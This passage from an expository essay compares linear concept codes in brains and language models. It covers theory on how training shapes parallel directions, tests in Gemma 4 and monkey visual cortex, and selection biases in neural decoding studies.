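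Yang, Saxe and Latham, whose formula for transfer errors appeared earlier, studied a linear network and allowed the directions in its hidden layer to be less than parallel. One matrix turns the input into hidden activity, and another turns that activity into an output, which is compared with a target during training. The two concepts are shape and colour, and both the inputs and the targets can depend on them in any way.

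Any such dependence is the sum of a constant, a part that varies with shape, a part that varies with colour, and an interaction that varies with their product. In the earlier toy system, k was the weight of the interaction. Let νx be the squared size of the interaction in the inputs divided by the squared size of the shape part, and let νy be the same ratio in the targets. The parallelism of shape in the inputs is then (1 − νx)/(1 + νx), which is the toy system's formula with νx in place of k².

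To solve the model, the researchers assume that the four parts are at right angles and that the second matrix is always the best one for the current hidden activity. Each part of the hidden activity then grows on its own. Let λ be the squared size of one part in the hidden layer, and λx and λy its squared sizes in the inputs and targets. Late in training, λ grows at a rate proportional to λxλy/λ, so λ² grows in proportion to λxλy. The ratio of interaction to shape in the hidden layer therefore tends to √(νxνy), and the parallelism of shape to

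$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

For example, inputs with νx = 0.25 have a parallelism of 0.6. If νy = 0, as in ordinary classification with separate target labels for shape and colour, the square root is zero and the final parallelism is 1. If νy = 1, the square root is 0.5 and the final parallelism is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

The case of νy = 1 arises when every combination has a target of its own, as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" do in a vocabulary where each word is a separate token. Yang, Saxe and Latham remark that νy may not be negligible in next-token prediction, because each target is a sample from a distribution. How large it is depends on how a concept affects the words that follow. Whether a subject is singular or plural often decides between "is" and "are" whatever the topic. At other times it decides between words that also depend on the topic,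 such as "pawn" and "pawns" in a text about chess or "violin" and "violins" in one about music. For two topics that are equally common, we can work out νy from how often each kind of choice occurs:

| How often number alone decides the next token, compared with number and topic together | νy | Parallelism in the targets | Final parallelism if νx = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
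| Equally often | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Three times as often | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Always | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Next-token prediction therefore pushes a concept towards a constant direction most strongly when the concept affects many words in the same way, as one would expect from the argument about reuse.

This result may differ from the cosines near 1 that Jiang and colleagues obtained with a separate token for every combination because their contexts often fixed one concept and left the rest open, while every example in the linear network fixes both. When Jiang and colleagues used only contexts that fixed two concepts together, their directions did not line up either. The networks also differ in other ways. For example, the linear one minimises squared error rather than cross-entropy.

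### Depth, starting weights and types of unit

With L hidden layers, under the further assumption that all layers contribute equally, the ratio of interaction to shape in the last hidden layer tends to

$$\nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\;\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$$

Adding layers makes the last layer follow the targets more closely, so depth increases parallelism only when the targets are more parallel than the inputs. If νx = 1 and νy = 0.25, which makes the targets more parallel, the last layer's parallelism is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.48 with three and 0.55 with nine. If we swap the two values, it falls from 0.33 to 0.17 and then 0.07 at the same depths.

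Within one network, parallelism changes steadily from the inputs to the last layer, so this part of the theory can't explain why linear methods often work best in a language model's middle layers.

The size of the starting weights affects the course of training but not its end point. If the combined influence of inputs and targets is stronger for shape than for the interaction, the shape part grows first. With very small starting weights, parallelism rises almost to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value. With very large ones, parallelism never exceeds its final value. Yang, Saxe and Latham trained small convolutional networks on pictures of coloured shapes and found that the highest parallelism reached during training fell as the starting weights increased. Two models trained on the same data, or one model at two stages of training, could therefore differ in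 how constant their directions are.

Real networks also have nonlinear units, such as sigmoid-like units, which level off for large inputs of either sign, and ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. In very wide networks with one hidden layer, sigmoid-like units gave results close to the linear theory, but with ReLUs the final parallelism depended more on the inputs and less on the targets. When νy = 0, the linear theory gives a parallelism of 1 for any inputs. With ReLUs, and with shape and colour equally strong, parallelism is 1 only if νx is at most 1. By the researchers' formula, it falls to zero when νx is about 3.5 and approaches −1 as νx grows further. These values describe the weighted sums that enter the units. Both types of unit weaken parallelism in their outputs.

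Most transformers use activation functions similar to the ReLU. If the result carries over to them, how concepts combine in the text a model reads may matter more than how they combine in the words it has to predict. This is a conjecture, because the researchers could not extend their solution to deep nonlinear networks.

### Tests in Gemma 4 and in monkeys

Yang, Saxe and Latham tested the weakening effect in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. They chose 18 pairs of languages, with 80 words and their translations for each pair, and treated switching from one language to the other as a concept. They took the difference between each word's vector and its translation's vector at the last layer, then averaged the cosines between the 80 differences. They repeated the measurement after replacing the nonlinearity in the last MLP block with a linear function.

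Parallelism rose for all 18 pairs, from an average of 0.21 to 0.24. The accuracy of a probe trained on half of the word pairs and tested on the other half rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell only for French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

The effect is consistent but small, and the test covered only single words without context at one layer of one model. The model was already trained, so the test didn't address the theory of how parallelism changes during training. The cosine of 0.21 may seem low for a concept that a probe recovers so well because it compares individual pairs of words, each with its own peculiarities. If those peculiarities were unrelated across pairs, the average directions of two sets of 40 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.91. Studies that compare averages can therefore report much higher parallelism for the same code.

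For the brain, the researchers used the public part of Majaj and colleagues' recordings from V4 and IT. They selected four of the eight object categories (fruits, animals, boats and tables) and classified them by two concepts, being natural and having limbs. Fruits and animals are natural, and animals and tables have limbs, if one counts a table's legs. They then compared, for example, the vector from boats to tables with the vector from fruits to animals.

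For both concepts, parallelism was about 0.68 higher in IT than in the same number of sites in V4. Probes trained in one context and tested in the other were 60% accurate for limbs and 66% for naturalness in IT, compared with 37% and 39% in V4. Chance is 50% in both areas. This fits the prediction that parallelism increases in later areas if the brain's targets are more parallel than its inputs. But nobody knows what the targets of learning in the visual system are, and we would also expect an increase if the visual system flattens object manifolds and lines them up, as DiCarlo and Cox proposed. The researchers report only one of the 210 designs of this kind that eight categories allow. One monkey provided 70 of the 88 V4 sites, and the result for the other monkey alone was in the same direction but noisier.

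### What depends on gradient descent

Gradient descent in a deep network requires calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the error at the output. Computers calculate this by passing error signals backwards through the network. A synapse in the cortex has access to the activity of the two cells it joins and to chemical signals that reach many cells at once. Neuroscientists still debate whether the cortex can approximate the backward pass, so it matters which of the results above depend on that pass.

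The argument from matching odds does not depend on the learning rule, because it assumes only that the probabilities are right. Yang, Saxe and Latham also cite a proof by Wang, Johnston and Fusi that networks trained on the labels of several concepts have perfectly constant directions in their last layer when they reach the lowest possible error. Any learning rule that reached this minimum would produce the same geometry.

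The argument about contexts that settle a concept and the formula for final parallelism both need gradient descent, or something that follows a similar path. In the linear network, the error keeps falling towards its minimum as the hidden activity grows, whatever the ratio of interaction to shape, so the error doesn't determine the parallelism. Gradient descent determines it by making the parts grow at particular rates. Another rule could reach an equally low error with different directions.

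The best-known candidates for learning in the brain are Hebbian rules, which strengthen a synapse when the cells on both sides are active together. Erkki Oja proposed a simple version in 1982. If a neuron has inputs x, weights w and activity y = w·x, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,y\,(x - y\,w)$$

where η sets the speed of learning. The first term is Hebbian and the second stops the weights from growing without limit. The weights come to point along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, mention later rules that let a group of neurons find several such directions together, and others that separate independent sources.

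In the toy system, activity has a variance of 1 along each of $e_1$ and $e_2$ and of k² along $e_3$. Suppose two neurons keep only the two directions with the most variance. If k is below 1, they discard the interaction, and the parallelism of shape rises to 1. If k is above 1, they keep the interaction and lose some information about shape or colour. A Hebbian rule can thus strengthen a linear format that already dominates the inputs. Rules for separating sources likewise start from inputs in which the sources add up linearly. Both kinds of rule could help explain why the brain preserves linear codes, but they don't explain well how it gets them from tangled inputs.

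### The cost of firing

A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and each spike uses energy. Whittington and colleagues used these two facts to explain why many neurons seem to respond to only one variable. Suppose two independent variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, range evenly from −1 to 1. The combination $0.8s_1 - 0.6s_2$ can be as low as −1.4, so a neuron that responds to it needs a baseline of 1.4 to avoid a negative firing rate. A neuron that responds to $s_1$ alone needs a baseline of only 1, although its activity varies just as much. If energy is measured as the average squared firing rate, two neurons that each mix the variables like this use about 70% more than two that each respond to one variable.

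The researchers proved that when activity can't be negative, the linear code with the smallest combined penalty on activity and weights gives each neuron at most one variable. In their simulations of small linear networks, removing the non-negativity constraint or either penalty made neurons mix variables. They used the theory to explain why rodents have separate cells for their location in a room and their position relative to objects. When objects always stayed in the same places, the two variables were no longer independent, and the simulated cells mixed them.

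The theorem assumes that the code is linear, so it can't explain why it would be. The paper as first published left out this assumption in its second theorem, and a corrected version shows with a counterexample that the theorem fails without it. Let $u = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and let four neurons fire at the rates

$$\max(0,u),\quad \max(0,v),\quad \max(0,-u),\quad \max(0,-v)$$

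Every neuron responds to both variables, but weighted sums of the rates still recover $s_1$ and $s_2$ exactly, because the first rate minus the third gives u and the second minus the fourth gives v. This code uses half the energy of the best linear one. Whittington and colleagues show that no non-negative code with equally large readout weights can use less.

Saving energy has led to a code that is perfectly decodable but has no constant direction for either variable. For example, when $s_2$ is 1, moving $s_1$ from −1 to 1 silences the fourth neuron and activates the first. When $s_2$ is −1, the same move silences the third and activates the second. The two changes involve different neurons, so their cosine is 0.

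*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* also leaves open how each variable should be represented within its own group of neurons. A later paper, *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), shows that separation depends on whether the variables' extreme values can occur together, not on full statistical independence. This result extends to variables such as angles on a circle, so separate groups of neurons can each contain a curved code.

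Little of this pressure exists in a language model. Values in the residual stream can be negative, and developers commonly penalise large weights but seldom large activations. The hidden units of an MLP with a ReLU are more like neurons, because they can't output negative numbers. Energy costs may explain some of what neuroscientists see in single neurons, but they don't give us a reason to expect concept directions in a residual stream.

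### Noise in neurons

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. A language model given the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Its answers vary because the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computed.

Noise favours redundancy, because averaging 100 neurons that carry the same signal with independent noise makes the noise ten times smaller. It also favours codes in which the patterns for different stimuli lie far apart, since it takes a larger disturbance to turn one into another. A code can have both properties without representing concepts as constant directions.

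Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes with different amounts of mixing. Each stimulus has K features, and each neuron responds to one particular combination of values of O of them. If Δ is the distance between the two most similar patterns and P is the energy, measured as the sum of squared firing rates, then

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{P} = \frac{2\,O}{K}$$

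More mixing therefore gives more distance for the same energy. With shape and colour, an unmixed code could have one neuron each for circle, square, red and blue, so two neurons respond to each picture. A fully mixed code also needs four neurons, one for each coloured shape. Suppose both codes use an energy of 2 and each neuron has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of mistaking a picture for one particular nearest neighbour is then about 8% in the unmixed code and 2% in the mixed one. Halving the noise reduces these chances to about 0.2% and 0.003%.

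A weighted sum recovers shape from the mixed code just as well, by adding the two circle neurons and subtracting the two square neurons. But going from square to circle involves one pair of neurons when the shape is red and the other pair when it is blue, so the parallelism of shape is 0. Likewise, among versions of the toy system with equal energy, the distance between the two most similar pictures is greatest at k = 1, where the shape directions in red and blue are at right angles.

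Mixing has drawbacks that limit this argument. For six features with ten values each, an unmixed code needs 60 neurons, one that mixes pairs of features needs 1,500, and one that mixes all six needs a million. In a fully mixed code, all wrong answers are equally close to the right one, so an error may get every feature of the stimulus wrong, while most errors in an unmixed code affect only one. Johnston and colleagues also assume that an ideal decoder reads the population, but real neurons may decode less well.

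Recordings show a good deal of mixing. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found nonlinear mixing in both areas in monkeys, though in more prefrontal than parietal neurons. A review of such work, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, describes neurons that combine variables by simple addition as a marginal finding. But the strength of the interaction across the population determines parallelism, and the number of mixed neurons doesn't measure that strength. Bernardi and colleagues found directions in a prefrontal area, too, that were similar enough to generalize.

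### Interference between features

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the features interfere with each other and disturb each reading somewhat as noise would. In the earlier example of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the disturbance from ten active features was small. For features with a strength of 1, it is typically 0.16 when 100 others are active, 0.31 when 400 are, and 0.49 when 1,000 are. A unit that reads one feature, with its threshold halfway between absent and present, will be wrong about 0.07%, 5% and 16% of the time in these three cases. Adding dimensions reduces the disturbance by the square root of their number, as adding neurons does with noise.

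Unlike noise, interference is the same whenever the model processes the same text. It depends on which other features are active, so it can shift a feature's readout in the same direction in every text about some topic, and averaging over those texts won't remove it. But later layers can correct for it if they can detect which other features are active.

Interference can also favour mixing. In the bound by Garg and colleagues, the number of active features matters much more than the number stored. For a million features with 20 active at once, about 88,400 dimensions were enough. If the layer instead gave each pair of features its own direction, it would have to store 500 billion pairs, but only 10 would need to be active at once, and about 43,100 dimensions would be enough. However, a unit that had to detect a single feature would need to add up the readings for every pair containing it.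 It therefore makes sense to mix features that later layers use together and to keep constant directions for those they use separately.

### Which causes the two systems share

Two causes of constant directions are plausibly present in both brains and language models. One is that units take weighted sums, and the other, following Johnston and Fusi, is that tasks use the same variables in similar ways. The most specific mathematical reasons to expect constant directions in a language model come from its objective and from gradient descent, and neither has an established counterpart in the brain. Limited energy and noise affect brains much more than models, and both can favour codes without constant directions. If some brain areas have roughly constant directions anyway, reuse of variables across tasks may be a fairly strong cause, and a model with little noise would have one less reason to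 mix its variables. It is uncertain whether models would therefore mix them less, because interference may create a similar pressure.

| Cause | Present in brains | Present in language models | Does it predict linear codes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that take weighted sums | Roughly | Yes | Yes, just before use, but not constant directions |
| Many tasks that use the same variables | Yes, in some settings | Probably, for widely used concepts | Yes, with roughly constant directions |
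| Softmax and cross-entropy | No established counterpart | Yes | Yes, in the last layer, if the odds of one concept don't depend on the others |
| Gradient descent | Unknown | Yes | Partly, depending on how concepts interact in inputs and targets |
| Hebbian learning | Probably | No | It can preserve strong linear structure in the inputs, but there is little reason to think it creates any |
| Non-negative firing and energy cost | Yes | Mostly absent | No; they can favour separate groups of neurons, or mixing if the code need not be linear |
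| Noise | Yes | Almost none | No; it favours redundancy and wide spacing, often through mixing |
| Interference between features | Possible, but hard to tell apart from noise | Yes | Not in general; it favours mixing for features used together |

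## Correcting for which variables neuroscientists report

Even if brains and language models share a cause of linear coding, we can argue from one to the other only if the brain findings are typical of brains. Neuroscientists have reported many variables that a weighted sum recovers from neural activity. For each one, they chose which neurons to record, what task to set, which decoder to fit, which signals to pursue and which results to write up. If these choices favor linear variables over nonlinear ones, linear variables will make up a larger share of published findings than of the variables in the brain.

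Researchers have documented several of these filters. We usually have to infer how much each one favours linear findings, and one or two could work against them.

### Which neurons experimenters record

The standard model treats a neuron in V1 as a linear filter on the image, followed by an adjustment for the activity of neighbouring neurons and a simple nonlinearity. In *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, Olshausen estimated how much of V1 this model explains, taking into account the neurons that experiments miss. Electrodes pick up large spikes more easily than small ones, and experimenters tend to pass over neurons that fire rarely or don't respond to their stimuli. He estimated that experimenters miss 50% to 60% of neurons because of their low firing rates and adequately sample about 40%. The model explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the responses of the adequately sampled neurons.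 Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 15% of V1, leaving about 85% unexplained. Olshausen and David Field published the argument in 2005, and the figures were rough estimates even then.

A later survey by the Allen Institute for Brain Science covered 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. According to Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*, fewer than 10% responded as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably but in more specialised ways, and the others did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. Technology Networks' *Nine out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* adds that the researchers already knew some neurons didn't fit the model but had not expected them to be the majority. The percentages depend on the instrument, since electrodes picked up a larger fraction of responsive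 neurons than calcium imaging did in mice under closely matched conditions.

The filter on neurons is well documented, but its effect on claims about linear codes is harder to establish, because a neuron that doesn't fit the textbook model can still contribute to a weighted sum. The filter probably makes directions look more constant than they are. A neuron that fires only for one particular combination of ten independent yes-or-no variables will fire for about one stimulus in a thousand, and an experimenter will probably discard it as silent. Such neurons carry the interactions between variables, which k represented in the toy system of shapes and colours. Without them, k looks smaller than it is and the directions look more nearly parallel. But discarding neurons also removes dimensions that a linear decoder could have used, so the same filter can make variables look less decodable than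 they are.

### What the task contains

In many experiments, neuroscientists record hundreds of neurons and find that a few dimensions capture most of the variance in the neurons' activity. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, attribute this to the simplicity of the tasks. They define neuronal task complexity, which one calculates by dividing the range of each task variable by how far that variable can change while neural activity stays similar, then multiplying the results.

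Gao and Ganguli proved that the complexity of a task sets an upper limit on the number of dimensions in the averaged neural activity. Suppose a monkey reaches in directions all around a circle, each reach takes 600 milliseconds, and activity stays similar over about 60 degrees and 100 milliseconds. The task's complexity is then about (360/60) × (600/100) = 36, leaving aside a constant factor. Recording ten times as many neurons would not raise the limit, but a more complex task would. Gao and Ganguli checked this account against recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys that reached in eight directions.

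A code with few dimensions doesn't necessarily make every variable linearly decodable, as the toy system with k = 0 showed. But simple tasks can hide nonlinearity in other ways. The average responses in an experiment with only two conditions can't reveal nonlinearity, because a weighted sum along the vector between two different average patterns always separates them.

A narrow range of stimuli can also make a curve look straight. If a population of neurons represents movement direction as a position on a ring, the best weighted sum of the neurons' activity accounts for 61% of the variance in the angle when the experimenter tests the full circle, and 99% when testing only half of it. Holding nuisance variables fixed can also hide nonlinearity, as Yang, Walker and colleagues complained. In each of these cases, the experimenter detects the variable but wrongly concludes that its code is linear.

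### The decoder's dictum

The choice of decoder has received more philosophical attention. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, examine an inference that they call the decoder's dictum: if a decoder can recover some information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

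1. If a decoder can tell two experimental conditions apart, the activity carries information about the difference.
2. If a population represents something, it must be possible to decode it, because other neurons have to.
3. To represent something is to carry information about it in a format that the system can use.
4. Downstream neurons combine their inputs more or less linearly, so a linear decoder is a reasonable stand-in for them, and whatever it recovers is in a usable format.

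The last step is why neuroscientists trust linear decoders more than nonlinear ones. A flexible enough decoder could recognise objects from activity in the eye, but that would not show that the eye represents objects. Ritchie and colleagues quote neuroscientists who warn that results from nonlinear methods may reflect properties of the algorithm, or that these methods may extract information the brain could not use.

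Ritchie and colleagues reject the dictum because linear decoders have a milder version of the same fault. They call these decoders "informationally greedy", meaning that they are good at exploiting any difference in the data, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, a linear decoder can tell from functional MRI of V1 which way a grating was tilted, although each measured volume of tissue is over 2 millimetres wide, too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that code orientation. Ritchie and colleagues list three explanations, and in each the decoder relies on some accident of sampling, large-scale layout or stimulus edges. In another experiment, a decoder identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5, the area that specialises in motion.

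A control experiment on worms is an even clearer case. In *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans*, Hallinen, Dempsey and colleagues (2021) decoded a worm's velocity from a weighted sum of its neurons' fluorescence. In 11 worms with a sensor for neural activity, the decoder accounted for a median of 56% of the variance in velocity. In 11 control worms, whose neurons contained a fluorescent protein that doesn't respond to activity, it still accounted for 30%. In the control worms, the decoder must have relied on traces of movement that remained after the researchers had corrected for them.

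Some arguments from linear decoding are not circular. Weighted sums of IT activity predicted which objects people find hard to recognise, but they could have failed to, as weighted sums of V4 activity did. The circularity arises when someone generalises about the format of neural codes. Neuroscientists choose a linear decoder because they assume that downstream neurons take weighted sums. Some, such as Kriegeskorte and Kievit (quoted by Ritchie and colleagues), then define a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of the neurons' activities can read it out. Under that definition, the observation that nearly everything the brain explicitly represents is linearly decodable would hold for any brain. The decoder's success also can't confirm that downstream neurons take weighted sums if that assumption was the reason for counting its success as evidence of representation.

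One way to address this problem is to compare decoding results with behaviour, which depends on how the brain uses its own activity. Ritchie and colleagues describe experiments in which people categorised an object faster when their brain activity lay further from the linear decoder's boundary. Psychologists had predicted this from models of decision-making, so the result gives some reason to think that the decoder's geometry is relevant to the brain. Ritchie and colleagues think that without such a model, a correlation between decoding accuracy and behaviour is not enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information, which may only be correlated with information it does use.

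### Strong signals and weak ones

Experimenters who don't know what a population of neurons codes often begin with its strongest signals, for instance by using principal component analysis to extract the directions along which activity varies most. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use artificial networks with known computations to explain how this can mislead neuroscientists. The experiments come from an earlier paper, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann's *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024).

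The researchers trained a small network to report two features of lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which no weighted sum of the entries can determine. The network learned to report both without error on new lists, and both had the same role, each determining one output. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the lists formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had no clear effect.

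Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, networks tend to learn simple features earlier, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. Second, there are more ways to compute a nonlinear feature. To report whether exactly one of two entries is 1, a network can check for "at least one" and "not both", or it can check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different patterns of activity. In a large network that mixes them, the variance belongs partly to the intermediate steps and is spread over more dimensions.

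To separate the two reasons, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. They then attributed to the hard feature all the variance that any function of its four entries could explain. By this measure, the gap was still large in networks that had learned both features together, but it vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first, where the hard feature sometimes explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

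The experiment documents a bias towards variables that are simple to compute. It isn't evidence that researchers overlook nonlinear codes, because the hard feature is nonlinear only in relation to the input. The network's final step is a weighted sum, so both features are in a linear format in the last hidden layer. A researcher who looked only at the first principal components would therefore miss a linearly coded variable, which would make linear codes seem rarer than they are. The bias towards simple variables favours linear findings to the extent that those variables are already linear in the input and stay linear. The easy feature was such a variable, and a linear decoder recovered it with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network.

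Weak signals are also harder to decode from noisy neurons. If each feature lies along one direction and noise is equal in all directions, then noise that makes a decoder wrong about the easy feature 2% of the time will make it wrong about the hard one 26% of the time. With few neurons and few trials, an experimenter could easily miss a variable that the animal depends on.

The bias is common but not universal. Features present in only 10% of training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. Transformers also tended to represent simpler features more strongly just before the output. But in one experiment, one type of image network favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn. Networks trained with one common method and random silencing of units also slightly favoured the hard feature. Whether brains have a similar bias is an open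 question. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that, if they do, the field may suffer from a "streetlight effect" by concentrating on the signals that are easiest to detect.

### Which results get written up

Publication plausibly favors variables that linear decoders can recover, but the evidence for this is indirect. If a linear decoder fails, the variable may be absent, represented nonlinearly, or too weak to detect with the number of neurons recorded. Ritchie and colleagues give an example from macaques. Single-neuron recordings show that certain face-selective areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, yet a decoder applied to functional MRI of the same areas could not recover it. Such ambiguous failures are hard to publish. If a nonlinear decoder succeeds, reviewers may suspect that it computed the variable itself instead of reading it from the neural activity. Only the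 success of a linear decoder has an interpretation that most neuroscientists accept.

Neuroscientists also face pressure in the other direction, because a ring or some other unexpected shape makes a more striking paper than one more variable that a weighted sum can recover. To find out which pressure is stronger, we would have to know what they tried and did not publish.

### A hypothetical correction

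Selective detection and reporting could make linear variables seem much more common than they are. As an invented example, suppose that a brain encodes 100 variables, 40 linear and 60 nonlinear, and that neuroscientists detect and report each linear variable with probability 0.8 and each nonlinear one with probability 0.1. On average, they will report 32 linear variables and 6 nonlinear ones, so about 84% of the reported variables will be linear, although the true share is 40%.

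In general, if L variables are linear and N are nonlinear, and the detection rates are a and b, then

$$\frac{\text{linear reports}}{\text{nonlinear reports}} = \frac{L}{N}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

Only the ratio of the detection rates affects the share. The last column of the table gives the true share for each pair of rates if 84% of reports in the literature are linear.

| Detection rate, linear | Detection rate, nonlinear | Reports if 40 of 100 variables are linear | Linear share of those reports | True linear share if 84% of reports are linear |
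|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 32 linear, 48 nonlinear | 40% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 32 linear, 24 nonlinear | 57% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 32 linear, 12 nonlinear | 73% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 32 linear, 6 nonlinear | 84% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 16 linear, 3 nonlinear | 84% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 32 linear, 3 nonlinear | 91% | 25% |

Most variables in the brain are still linear if linear variables are only twice as easy to detect as nonlinear ones, but most are not if linear variables are eight times as easy to detect. The published findings are compatible with either ratio, so we can learn little from counting them until we have some idea of what the ratio is.

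Mistaking nonlinear codes for linear ones inflates the linear share of reports further. Suppose 12 of the 60 nonlinear variables look linear because the experimenters held a nuisance variable fixed or tested a narrow range, and these 12 are detected at the linear rate of 0.8. Linear reports then rise from 32 to about 42, which is 90% of the roughly 46 total reports. Nearly a quarter of the linear reports would be mistaken, and the correction in the table would not reveal these errors.

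Nobody has measured the real ratio, and the brain may not contain a definite number of variables, for the reason Smith illustrated with coloured shapes. One could estimate detection rates by applying the usual methods of neuroscience to artificial networks that compute known variables. The rate would be close to zero for some formats. Lampinen and colleagues mention homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system can therefore use a variable in every step even though no simple decoder recovers it. But this method is too slow for many practical purposes, so brains are unlikely to compute this way.

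The correction applies to generalisations about the brain and largely leaves individual findings unchanged. If a weighted sum recovers object categories from inferior temporal cortex across changes in position, size and pose, that remains true however many nonlinear variables neuroscientists have missed elsewhere. The correction matters when someone infers from the variables found to be linear that the next one will probably be linear too.

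### Comparing linear decoders with flexible ones

A defender of the brain evidence can reply that neuroscientists sometimes test the alternative to linear coding. In *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) note that traditional linear methods are still common, and recommend always comparing a decoder built to test a hypothesis about the neural code with a more flexible one. If the flexible decoder does much better on the same data, the hypothesis probably misses something important.

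The comparison used three datasets. In two of them, monkeys moved a cursor while electrodes recorded from motor or somatosensory cortex, and the decoders estimated the cursor's velocity. In the third, they estimated a rat's position from activity in its hippocampus. The linear method was a Wiener filter, which takes a weighted sum of spike counts over several time bins. The flexible method was an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for earlier inputs.

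| Brain area | Neurons | Variance explained by the linear decoder | Variance explained by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | 164 | 78% | 88% |
| Somatosensory cortex | 52 | 75% | 86% |
| Hippocampus | 46 | 35% | 62% |

A simpler neural network without memory did almost as well as the LSTM, so most of the LSTM's advantage over the linear decoder seems to come from nonlinearity. For movement, the linear decoder recovered nearly nine-tenths of what the LSTM did, so it is fair to describe the code as roughly linear, but for position the linear decoder recovered little more than half.

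Even the result for position depends on how one frames the question. On recordings from the hippocampus, the naive Bayes decoder that Glaser and colleagues also tried did almost as well as the neural networks. For each possible location, it adds up every neuron's evidence that the rat is there, then picks the most probable location. The evidence for one location is roughly a weighted sum of spike counts. The hippocampal code may therefore be much closer to linear for the question "is the rat here?" than for "how far along is the rat?", although this kind of decoder can also use prior knowledge of where the rat is likely to be.

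Linear decoding did better in worms. Hallinen and colleagues recorded from most of the 188 neurons in the head, which nearly removes the problem of choosing neurons. They tried several linear and nonlinear models, and a simple weighted sum of each neuron's activity and its rate of change was among the best at decoding velocity. This supports linear codes, but less strongly than it seems to. Glaser and colleagues explain that a flexible decoder needs more data, so a linear one can perform better on a short or noisy recording even if the true relation is curved.

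In these four cases, a weighted sum recovered most of the available information about movement but a much smaller share of the information about position, so the ratio of detection rates probably varies with the kind of variable. The two comparisons also undermine the suspicion that linear decoders succeed only because nobody tries anything else, though neither shows how the brain reads the activity.

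### What brain-wide surveys can settle

Brain-wide surveys address a different selection effect, in which researchers report only the areas where decoding works. In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience laboratories, published recordings from hundreds of thousands of neurons across most of the mouse brain. Researchers who record nearly everywhere can't report only the successful areas, and a failure in one area is informative because they applied the same method to all the others.

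But every mouse in that survey performed the same visual decision task, which involves only a few variables, such as stimulus position, choice and reward. By Gao and Ganguli's argument, recording from more neurons and areas doesn't add variables that the task leaves out. Such a survey can therefore show where in the brain a weighted sum recovers the animal's choice, but not what share of all the variables a mouse needs are represented linearly.

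### Reading a decoding study for these filters

The experiment by Majaj and colleagues on object recognition shows what to look for in a study. Nuisance variables varied enough across their images that the linear code was not a product of holding those variables fixed. They also reported which combinations of brain area and decoder failed, so readers can compare the successes with the total tested. They fitted decoders directly to the labels, so they could detect a variable even if it did not account for most of the variance in neural activity.

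The weak point is that the researchers tried no decoder more flexible than a weighted sum. In the earlier IT experiment that DiCarlo and Cox cite, nonlinear classifiers brought little benefit over linear ones. Together, the two experiments are good evidence about object categories in IT, but they provide no evidence about variables that nobody tested.

Bernardi and colleagues handled the choice of variable more thoroughly by testing all 35 ways to split their eight conditions into equal groups. Few experiments are small enough for this. Otherwise, it helps to know how many variables the researchers tried and how well the same decoder performs on data that can't contain the signal, such as the recordings from the control worms. If a study reports one successful contrast between two conditions, with everything else held constant and no other decoder for comparison, it shows that the activity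 differs between the conditions but provides very little evidence about the format of the code.

### The same filters in studies of language models

Researchers who study language models avoid some of these problems. They can record every unit without noise and easily generate thousands of varied sentences, so they have less reason to use a narrow task. But they still choose which concepts to test, and usually choose ones that are easy to label. They also prefer linear probes for much the same reason neuroscientists do: a flexible probe might compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. Some of their methods, such as the reading vectors of Zou and colleagues, also rank signals by variance.

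Untrained networks are a useful control. If a probe recovers a concept almost as well from a model with random weights as from the trained model, its success shows little about what the trained model has learned. This was the case for the easy feature in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues.

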